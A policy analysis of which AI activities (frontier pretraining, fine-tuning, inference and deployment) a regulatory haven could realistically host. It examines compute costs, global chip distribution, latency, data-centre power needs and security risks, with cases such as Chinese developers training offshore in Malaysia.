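# Which AI activities could a regulatory haven host: frontier pretraining, fine-tuning or deployment?

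## What is a regulatory haven for AI, and what could it host?

If a government limits the development of highly capable AI systems, developers may do the same work in another country. For example, country A might require a licence to train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, or cap the size of such training runs. Country B has no such rule. A developer in A that plans a large training run for next year considers moving it to B. Whether A's limit still achieves anything depends on what the developer can move, and on whether that is the work A's government was worried about.

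A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by restricting it less than others do. Tax havens are the most familiar kind. Palan, in *History of tax havens*, defines them as jurisdictions that deliberately write laws to ease transactions by non-residents, so that a transaction's legal location differs from its real one. Ship registries work similarly. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, owners in Greece, China and Japan have the largest fleets, while Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands keep the largest registers.

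Palan includes intention in the definition because so many countries offer foreigners some tax advantage that even the United States would otherwise qualify. The political scientist Thomas Rixen, quoted by the Tax Justice Network (2016), goes further, describing the rules of offshore financial centres as designed to circumvent other countries' laws. For AI, a looser test that doesn't require intention is more useful, because a government that has not passed an AI law and has no wish to undermine anyone else's can still draw developers away from stricter places. But a haven must attract AI activity, so a country with no AI rules and no AI developers would not qualify.

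### The stages of a model's life

AI development is a series of stages with quite different needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, different developers sometimes carry out different stages. A haven could therefore host one stage without the others. The main thing passed from one stage to the next is a file containing the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.

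Researchers first train small models to compare designs, data mixtures and training settings before they commit money to a big run. Staff and contractors also collect raw data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material, which can take a lot of labour. This stage requires staff time and some computing, and it produces a recipe consisting of a design, a cleaned dataset and a list of settings. Most of the recipe is knowledge that a researcher can carry on a laptop or remember.

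Pretraining is the first and usually most data-heavy stage of training. The model predicts pieces of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly after each batch, based on its errors. Over trillions of examples, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but tends to continue a user's text instead of answering it.

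Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions or handles a special field. More generally, fine-tuning means further training of any existing model on such a set, by whoever holds the weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring method rates each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may reflect the preferences of human raters or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. RL uses a very large number of attempts and produces a model that is better at the tasks and often works through problems in steps before answering. Because the model has to run to make these attempts, much of the hardware's work in RL resembles ordinary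 use.

Once test results satisfy the developer, it decides who may run the model. Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own model, for example for research, whether or not it ever releases the model. In external deployment, customers use the model through an app or through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. A developer can also publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify. Deployment combines the finished weights with other software, such as tools and filters against harmful requests, to produce a working service. These filters are separate from the weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model elsewhere without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts internal deployment among the things outsiders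 know least about, and a country could host a very capable model that nobody outside one company had ever used.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It requires the model's weights, a request and chip time. The outputs can be text, images or code, or actions if the developer has connected the model to a browser or other tools. Every form of deployment consists of inference.

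The last category is modification by people other than the original developer. Users of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, including to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, so it does not require the teacher's weights. Because it needs an existing teacher, distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread capabilities quickly. Both methods build on someone else's expensive training and produce a new set of weights in whatever country the modifier works.

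### Hardware, company, staff and users

Each of these stages involves hardware, a company that owns or rents it, staff who direct it and, eventually, users. All four can be in different countries. "Host" here means the country or territory where the hardware is, regardless of where the company, staff and users are.

A case from Malaysia shows how widely the four can be separated. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives Abroad* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, because they expected large changes to be difficult once they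 were abroad. Their employer had rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data centre, with advanced Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The employer had first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit customers more strictly, the data centre asked for a Malaysian entity instead, so the employer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

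An official who had to decide which country's rules applied could defend several answers, depending on whether the rule was based on the location of the chips, the customer, the staff or the weights. The chips were in Malaysia throughout training. The customer on the rental contract was Malaysian on paper and had an offshore parent company, but a Chinese business gave the orders. The staff lived in China and had done much of the work there. The weights were produced in Malaysia and left the country in luggage, for use by a developer that had always planned to take the model home.

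The governments involved picked different ones. In a statement that AFP reported in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said that it was checking for breaches of domestic law, but that servers with AI chips are not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres are free to make their own commercial decisions. US officials go by the parent company instead. Under May 2026 guidance from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any entity whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargo, which includes China. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that the subsidiary's physical location makes no difference. Registering a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore does not avoid the licence requirement,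 provided that someone can trace the parent.

The same ambiguity affects users. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). Those customers are Singaporean by legal seat but Chinese by headquarters.

### Three reasons to go abroad

Developers may take work abroad to avoid rules on AI development, to avoid rules on AI use, or to get hardware they cannot buy at home. News reports and policy debates often conflate these motives, although evidence about one is of little use in assessing the others.

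The opening example, with its licence or cap on training, belongs to the first group. United Nations University warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move development to a laxer jurisdiction instead of stopping it. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, uses the term "regulatory flight" for decisions not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. In its lobbying, OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", the exploitation of differences between countries' rules, will push development towards places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that warning and disputes the belief behind it, that safety oversight slows developers so much that countries must give it up to stay competitive. OpenAI's warning is also weak evidence of what stricter rules would make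 it do, because the company would benefit from lighter rules at home.

A developer's incentive to move depends on the kind of rule it faces at home. An audit adds cost and delay, which the developer can weigh against the considerable cost of moving. A cap makes any training run above it illegal, so the developer can lawfully do that run only elsewhere. Experience with paperwork requirements could therefore understate how many developers would try to leave under a hard limit.

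Rules on use, by contrast, usually depend on where the customer is. If country A forbids a service to its residents, a developer that moves its servers to country B must still either give up A's market or serve it illegally. OpenAI temporarily gave up the Italian market in 2023, when it cut off ChatGPT there over a regulatory question, and it did not have to move any data centres to do so. Legislators can also write rules to stop developers from escaping them by relocating. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites an interpretation of the European Union's AI Act under which some provisions are meant to prevent developers from avoiding the Act by moving themselves or their systems.

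The Malaysian case belongs to the third group. The Chinese developer wanted American chips, and the nearest ones it could rent were abroad; it was not trying to escape Chinese rules on AI. TechSpot, citing people familiar with the work, reported that the larger companies Alibaba and ByteDance also ran portions of their large-scale training on offshore clusters. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved against this practice with a rule on remote access, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia,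 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion.

These cases are good evidence that a developer can run substantial training in a country where it has neither its headquarters nor most of its staff, but much weaker evidence that a developer would leave home to escape a safety rule. The Chinese government did not stop the Chinese companies from going abroad, and it responded publicly to the Malaysian reports by opposing pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China. A developer that evades its own government's cap, by contrast, would face a home regulator with power over its executives, its bank accounts and its right to sell in that country.

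### The "offshore AI" argument

The worry about havens is almost as old as the current debate on regulating AI. In *Offshore*, a June 2023 article in Lawfare, the security scholar Brian Nussbaum compares AI regulation with the fight against money laundering. He imagines a firm that wants to sway a neighbouring country's election with machine-written misinformation, which its home country forbids. So a holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Each country sees only one piece of the arrangement, and perhaps no piece breaks the local law.

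Nussbaum expects enough firms to behave this way to seriously undermine regulation. Nussbaum does not think small islands are the only possible havens, since Delaware has long competed for company registrations within the United States. If owners can escape rules by registering enormous, easily tracked ships in Panama or Liberia, constraining the owners of purely digital assets should be even harder. Nussbaum's remedies also come from finance. Large technology companies would police their customers as banks do, and investigators from several countries would work together, though Nussbaum concedes that this may not work very well.

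Nussbaum's argument is persuasive about the activity it describes, in which an election firm licenses an existing model and runs it, perhaps after some adaptation. The scheme doesn't require anyone to build a frontier model. Nussbaum acknowledged that in 2023 the most effective systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, and the argument relied on models becoming smaller and cheaper to run. The shipping comparison fits frontier pretraining much less well. A shipowner can change flags by filing papers, and the ship keeps its route. A developer that faces a cap on training in country A needs more than a new company address in country B. It has to find tens of thousands of chips there, with a building and a power supply to match.

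The stage that is hardest to move is not necessarily the most dangerous. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that frontier AI laws largely rely on the assumption that more pretraining is the path to more capable models, and that this assumption was weakening as developers turned to methods such as longer reasoning when a model is used. Every activity therefore needs to be judged on two points: whether a permissive country could realistically attract it, and whether it carries the risk that limits on frontier AI are meant to reduce. A haven defeats country A's limit only where both are true.

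## How much computing does each activity need?

A country can attract an activity only if it has or can get the hardware for it. Training a frontier model takes about a million times as much computing as a sizeable fine-tuning job, and answering one question takes a few seconds of a single chip's time. Two formulas and a rental price are enough to make these rough estimates.

### Counting operations

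Researchers measure training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and a run's total depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it trains on. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The usual rule appears in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

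The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. Going through the same data twice doubles the computation.

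Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing this figure by 6 and by the number of parameters gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

Inference needs only the forward pass:

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) adds a term for attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it. This term grows with the length of the text, so longer texts need more computing per token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. For these models, both formulas count only the active parameters, although the hardware still has to keep all the parameters in memory.

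Distillation and RL require both formulas. The inference rate applies to generating the teacher's text or the model's attempts, and the training rate applies to learning from them.

### Converting FLOP to dollars

A chip's data sheet gives its peak speed, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that they achieve. With that, the cost of renting chips for a job is:

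Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the speed of Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips. It also assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip running at 25% utilisation performs about 8.9 × 10^17 useful operations in an hour, at a cost of $2.25.

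Suppose someone in country B wants to fine-tune an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on one billion tokens, which is a lot of text for fine-tuning. The training formula gives 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which takes about 470 chip-hours and costs roughly $1,000. Even at the least favourable ends of the two ranges, the cost is about $2,400. Four ordinary servers with eight chips each would finish overnight.

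On the same assumptions, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 560 million chip-hours and costs nearly $1.3 billion. Across the assumed ranges, the cost varies from $600 million to $2.8 billion.

| Activity | Example | FLOP | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering one request | 70 billion parameters; 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 1.3 × 10^15 | about 0.001 | under one cent |
| Fine-tuning | 70 billion parameters; one billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 470 | $1,000 |
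| Training an older large model | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 43 million | $100 million |
| Training a frontier model | a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 560 million | $1.3 billion |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Epoch AI usually puts utilisation in large runs higher, at 30–50%, which would bring the frontier run below $1.1 billion. RL would raise the cost because it uses chips less efficiently, and so would higher chip prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, reports that hourly prices had already risen by about 30% that year. The fine-tuning figure also leaves out staff, data and failed attempts, which could easily cost more than the chips. All of these adjustments are small compared with the millionfold gap between the frontier run and fine-tuning.

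A longer training run would not close the gap either. With 10,000 chips, the frontier run would take more than six years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer that starts later with better chips and algorithms overtakes one that started earlier. Finishing 560 million chip-hours in nine months takes about 85,000 H100s running continuously.

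The computing needed to reach the frontier also keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while a dollar spent on chips buys only about 49% more performance each year. A host that spent the same amount every year would therefore fall behind the frontier by a factor of more than three annually.

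### The largest known runs

The frontier run in this example is about as large as any publicly known. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that its predecessor, Grok-3, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Larger runs have probably taken place since. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the biggest runs of late 2026 would use well over 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. But developers have not always followed the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that OpenAI would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5 to keep up the jumps between earlier GPT versions, but it used less. Total compute could also grow through more RL on a base model of the same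 size.

Developers rarely disclose how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. They can calculate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from the number of parameters and tokens using the training formula. If they don't know those numbers, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known, a method that Epoch AI found to be wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than company comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so its estimate ranged from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A government could not enforce a precise limit on the size of training runs with estimates this loose. It would need records from the developer or the data centre, and if the data centre is in a haven, the haven's government may not want to help.

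### The experiments before the final run

The final training run accounts for only part of what a developer spends on computing to produce a model. The developer also pays for small trial runs beforehand, synthetic data (training text generated by other models), tests of ideas that fail, and models it never releases.

Denain and Wu estimated how large this other part is. They already had figures for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. Then two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed research computing bills of $141 million and $216 million over twelve months. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models, converted it to dollars with the cost formula, and compared the result with the bill. They matched each spending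 period with the models released one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's training months before its release. For uncertain inputs such as utilisation and price, they drew 50,000 sets of random values from plausible ranges.

Final runs took 22.6% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The agreement among three very different companies is good evidence that experiments usually cost more than the final run, but the exact shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and Denain and Wu could only narrow its cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the research total still includes the experiments for them. Z.ai's total omits the hardware it owns. The study also measures spending rather than operations. Chips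 sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Based on these shares, reaching the frontier would cost a newcomer in country B much more than the $1.3 billion for the final run. If final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of research computing, a developer that had to work everything out for itself would pay roughly $5–13 billion in total. No one has shown that the ratio holds at this scale, but a government that budgets for only one training run will probably get a mediocre model.

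A company behind the frontier can instead learn from others by reading papers, picking up rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, or studying how that model behaves. Knowing that an approach works also helps, because the company can stop pursuing other ideas. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their computing budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Both Chinese companies nevertheless released a series of models while spending less than 5% as much as OpenAI on research computing.

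Unlike either kind of newcomer, an established developer that moves abroad has already done many of its experiments, and most are small enough to continue at home under a cap that applies only to large runs. It needs the haven only for the final run, much like the engineers who flew to Malaysia after preparing at home. It can also afford that run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1.3 billion run would equal less than two weeks of that spending. The realistic candidates for frontier pretraining in a haven are therefore companies already at the frontier, and perhaps a state willing to spend as much as they do.

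### Who uses the world's AI chips?

To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

OpenAI reports that the data centres it uses reached 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Its central estimates for the other large American developers are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Google and Meta figures are especially uncertain because both companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other businesses.

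The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI therefore had 10–15% of the chips running worldwide, and all five developers together had 38–51%.

So companies other than the frontier developers used roughly half of the world's AI computing. Some were smaller developers, and others ran open-weight models, generated video or chose which posts and advertisements to show people. Many of the chips they used could run a language model at short notice if someone paid enough. A haven would therefore not need a frontier developer's permission or hardware to host inference.

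Pretraining is harder to fit into this spare half because a developer needs all the chips at once, and in an ordinary run they must sit close together to combine their results after every batch. Ownership is also more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a newcomer that wants a large block of existing chips will usually have to ask an American company for it. The spare share may also shrink, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI illustrates this, without forecasting it, with two developers that start with a fifth of the total and quadruple their computing each year while the world's triples. They would hold about 80% within five years.

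### Inference is small, large and easy to divide

Answering one request takes very little computing. Epoch AI modelled how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack could produce about 400,000 tokens, or 400 answers, per second. The estimate accounts for data movement as well as FLOP, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Epoch AI also adjusted the results to match 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model.

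Total computing for inference, however, can easily exceed that for training. Under the formulas, training takes six operations per parameter for each token and inference takes two, so inference matches training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens per second across its platforms, a rate that would reach 47 trillion in eleven hours, though it spreads this load over many models, most of them probably far smaller. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used only around 5% of the total.

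The work can also be split among racks that run independently. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack has more than 13 terabytes of memory, so each rack can hold the whole model and serve its own users. Epoch AI could therefore estimate the capacity of the world's newest Nvidia chips by multiplying one rack's output by the number of racks. The 48,000 racks sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are typical of agents that work through large amounts of code.

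Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. At 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept, those 500 million tokens per second would keep about 14 million agent sessions running at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes a longer-range estimate from projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. It calculates how many top-end chips manufacturers could build with that memory, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run. This gives 33–171 million agents running at once on today's leading models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Because agents can work around the clock, those on the leading models alone could match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

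These numbers describe capacity, not useful work, and some of the chips may start running later than planned because data centres take time to build. The numbers will also soon be out of date. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents grew much faster than the raw speed of the chips, which rose 2.6-fold. Demand may be growing even faster, as Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest an increase of about tenfold a year. If so, a host with a few spare racks should have little trouble finding customers.

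A small host can take on a proportionate share of deployment. With one percent of the chips in Li and Bye's projection, it could run between 330,000 and 1.7 million agents on leading models as soon as it switched the chips on. But a frontier training run that takes nine months would take 75 years on one percent of its chips.

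## Why do training and inference data centres go to different places?

A data centre that is much too small for frontier training can be more than large enough for inference. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its fleet, OpenAI needs roughly 1.1 kilowatts of power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the nine-month frontier run on 85,000 H100s needs about 95 megawatts (MW). In a country that could offer only 10 MW, the same run would take seven years. But 10 MW could power about 50 racks, each with 72 GB200 chips, allowing 0.2 MW per rack including cooling. If each rack produces 400 short answers per second, the site could give 170 million people ten answers a day. Demand is uneven, so the real number would be lower, but the site could still serve a medium-sized country.

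### What a training campus needs

The chips in an ordinary training run need very fast links and must stand close together, so all their power has to be delivered to one site. The 95 MW figure assumes a nine-month run; finishing the same run in three months would need about 285 MW. A run ten times as large would need nearly a gigawatt even over nine months.

These requirements have grown quickly. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter to the control of dangerous AI, partly because they might host its training. They relied on an estimate that a 10 MW data centre was large enough, and between 325 and 1,400 sites worldwide had reached that size. One of their examples was an Amazon data centre in South Africa with a 10 MW solar farm. A site like that could no longer train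 a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. Their argument remains more plausible for India, where Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt over ten years.

How soon the power arrives matters more than its price. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the nine-month run costs about $50 million, or 4% of the $1.3 billion rental cost. Halving the price would save the developer $25 million, but leaving 85,000 chips idle for lack of power would waste about $140 million in rent every month. Delay can also leave a campus too small. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year and a campus planned for today's largest run opens two years late, the largest runs will by then be 25 times as big.

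According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the United States has one of the fastest times to power in the world, although a grid connection can take years in some regions. American developers also build power plants beside their data centres faster than developers in most other major economies. This lets them bypass the grid queue, though they still depend on scarce gas turbines.

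A campus also needs investors who will pay for chips that lose value quickly. Brookings counts sovereign wealth among the main advantages of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, along with cheap energy and permissive siting rules. A country with spare electricity but little capital has to persuade a foreign company to take the political risk of building there.

Finally, the developer has to protect the weights from theft. Kimi K2.6's weights would fit on a portable drive, so a thief could carry away the result of a billion-dollar training run. Inference can make theft easier, because every site that serves a model needs a copy. A developer with a very capable unreleased model therefore has a reason to run it at only a few well-guarded sites, even though the computing would be easy to spread across many.

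### How far can a server be from its users?

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 5 milliseconds (ms) per 1,000 km. If a user in Frankfurt sends a request to a server in São Paulo, roughly 10,000 km away, the distance adds about 100 ms for the trip there and back. The real delay can be up to twice as long, because cables don't run in straight lines and switching equipment takes time.

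| Service | Time without the distance | Added by 10,000 km | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice: the pause before a reply | 0.2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 50% |
| Chat: an answer of 300 tokens | 8.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds | about 1% |
| Agent: a one-hour task with 500 exchanges with the user's computer | 60 minutes | 50 seconds | about 1.4% |

In spoken conversation, people typically leave about a fifth of a second between speakers, so an extra tenth of a second is noticeable, especially as the model needs some of that gap to work out its reply. In chat, the server sends each word as the model generates it, so distance adds a delay only once, at the start. The chat example assumes a slow 35 tokens per second, but a faster model would still take several seconds to finish.

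The agent example is deliberately unfavourable because every step has to cross the ocean and back. If the agent's tools run in the same data centre as the model, distance matters only when the user gives the instructions and receives the result.

Text chat, coding agents and large overnight jobs can therefore go almost anywhere with a good internet connection. So can a developer's internal deployment, in which many agents work on research with little human contact. Voice services need a server in the same part of the world, but not necessarily in the same country. A server in Madrid is less than 2,000 km from Berlin and adds under 20 ms of delay.

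Data-localisation rules, which require certain data to stay in a country or region, can restrict inference even where distance does not matter. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying* describes the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets four levels of required European ownership and localisation, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. Its aim is effectively to keep non-European providers from operating cloud infrastructure for sensitive workloads. Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings* covers products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell in response to such demands, which give customers more control over data or let them run models locally.

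Such rules disadvantage havens because they push companies to run inference in the customer's own country. But they apply to particular kinds of customers and data, and a company that uses its own model for research may not have either kind.

### The Oxford census of cloud regions

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map where cloud customers around the world can rent AI chips. They took lists of cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres in one area) from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. For each region, they recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could choose as of October 2023. They also interviewed ten experts, three from the cloud companies.

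They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered AI chips. China had 27 of those 101 and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The newest chip, the H100, was available in nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries into three groups by their best chip. The "Compute North" was the seventeen countries with the H100 or the A100, an earlier chip also suited to training. The "Compute South" was the thirteen with only the V100, a 2017 chip more useful for inference. The "Compute Desert" was all other countries, including nine whose cloud regions had no AI chips.

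US export controls explain why China had older chips, but not why Brazil or Indonesia did. The interviewed experts said that cloud companies put their strongest chips near the first large AI developers, which were American. Developers elsewhere could usually send their training jobs to the United States without losing much performance, they said, so demand in other countries did not necessarily lead anyone to build there. For inference, the experts cited delay in services such as voice assistants and the cost of moving data. Their account is not conclusive, because it comes from ten people recruited through the researchers' own networks, but it fits the latency figures. It also suggests that developers were already sending training across borders for convenience well before any government tried to limit it.

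In 2025, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated their exercise in *AI Compute Sovereignty* and added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the new counts.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| of which suited to training | 17 | 24 |
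| of which suited to inference only | 13 | 9 |

Some of the increase comes from the added providers, and coverage shrank in South America. In 2023 Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru all had regions with AI chips, but in 2025 only Brazil did. US companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Most host countries therefore provide land and power for a foreign company that also answers to its home government.

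Both censuses count places rather than chips, which is their main weakness. A region with a few A100s counts as much as one with tens of thousands of H100s. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions in 2025, or about 20%, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 ended up there, and about 10% in China. So while 24 countries could train some kind of model in a public cloud, far fewer could train one at the frontier. Even a large national project can fall well short. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

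The censuses also leave out private data centres, which can change a country's position quickly. Malaysia was in the Compute South in October 2023, when its only cloud region had V100 chips. By March 2025, Chinese engineers were training a model there on much better chips.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has since developed the method further in *AI compute*, which uses smaller geographical units and sorts chips into those suited to training, to fine-tuning and inference, or to inference alone. It classes the V100 as suited to fine-tuning and inference. By that standard, every country in the 2023 Compute South could already host fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs so few chips that it can be done wherever inference can.

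### Which work can go to which country?

A foreign site also exposes a developer to theft, local law and physical attack, and the danger depends on what the site does. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, discussed these risks in August 2026. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, cutting their power and setting off fire-suppression systems whose water caused more damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

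Brookings argues that the United States should decide "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions and under what conditions". The criteria in its August paper are the type of computing, the host's laws, security and relations with the United States, who owns and operates the site, and whether technical measures, contracts or diplomacy could reduce the risks. Brookings plans to publish a full framework within nine months. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer.

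The paper describes four dangers. Spies or insiders could steal weights or sabotage systems. The host government could lawfully demand data or changes to operations. It could also gain leverage over a company that could not easily move elsewhere, or over the United States. An enemy could destroy the site, and no agreement with the host can rule that out.

Frontier training scores badly on all four, because it puts weights, code and data in one facility that would take a long time to replace. Brookings places inference for research in the same sensitive category, so internal deployment would be harder to move to a haven than it looks from latency and the number of chips alone.

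Serving a model to the public is less vulnerable to physical attack than training one, because the developer can send users to another site if one goes down. But if the model's weights are secret, they are still worth stealing. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so whoever runs or fine-tunes it risks little more than the hardware and the users' data. Open-weight models can therefore be run and fine-tuned in countries where no frontier developer would keep its own secret weights.

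### Local opposition in the United States

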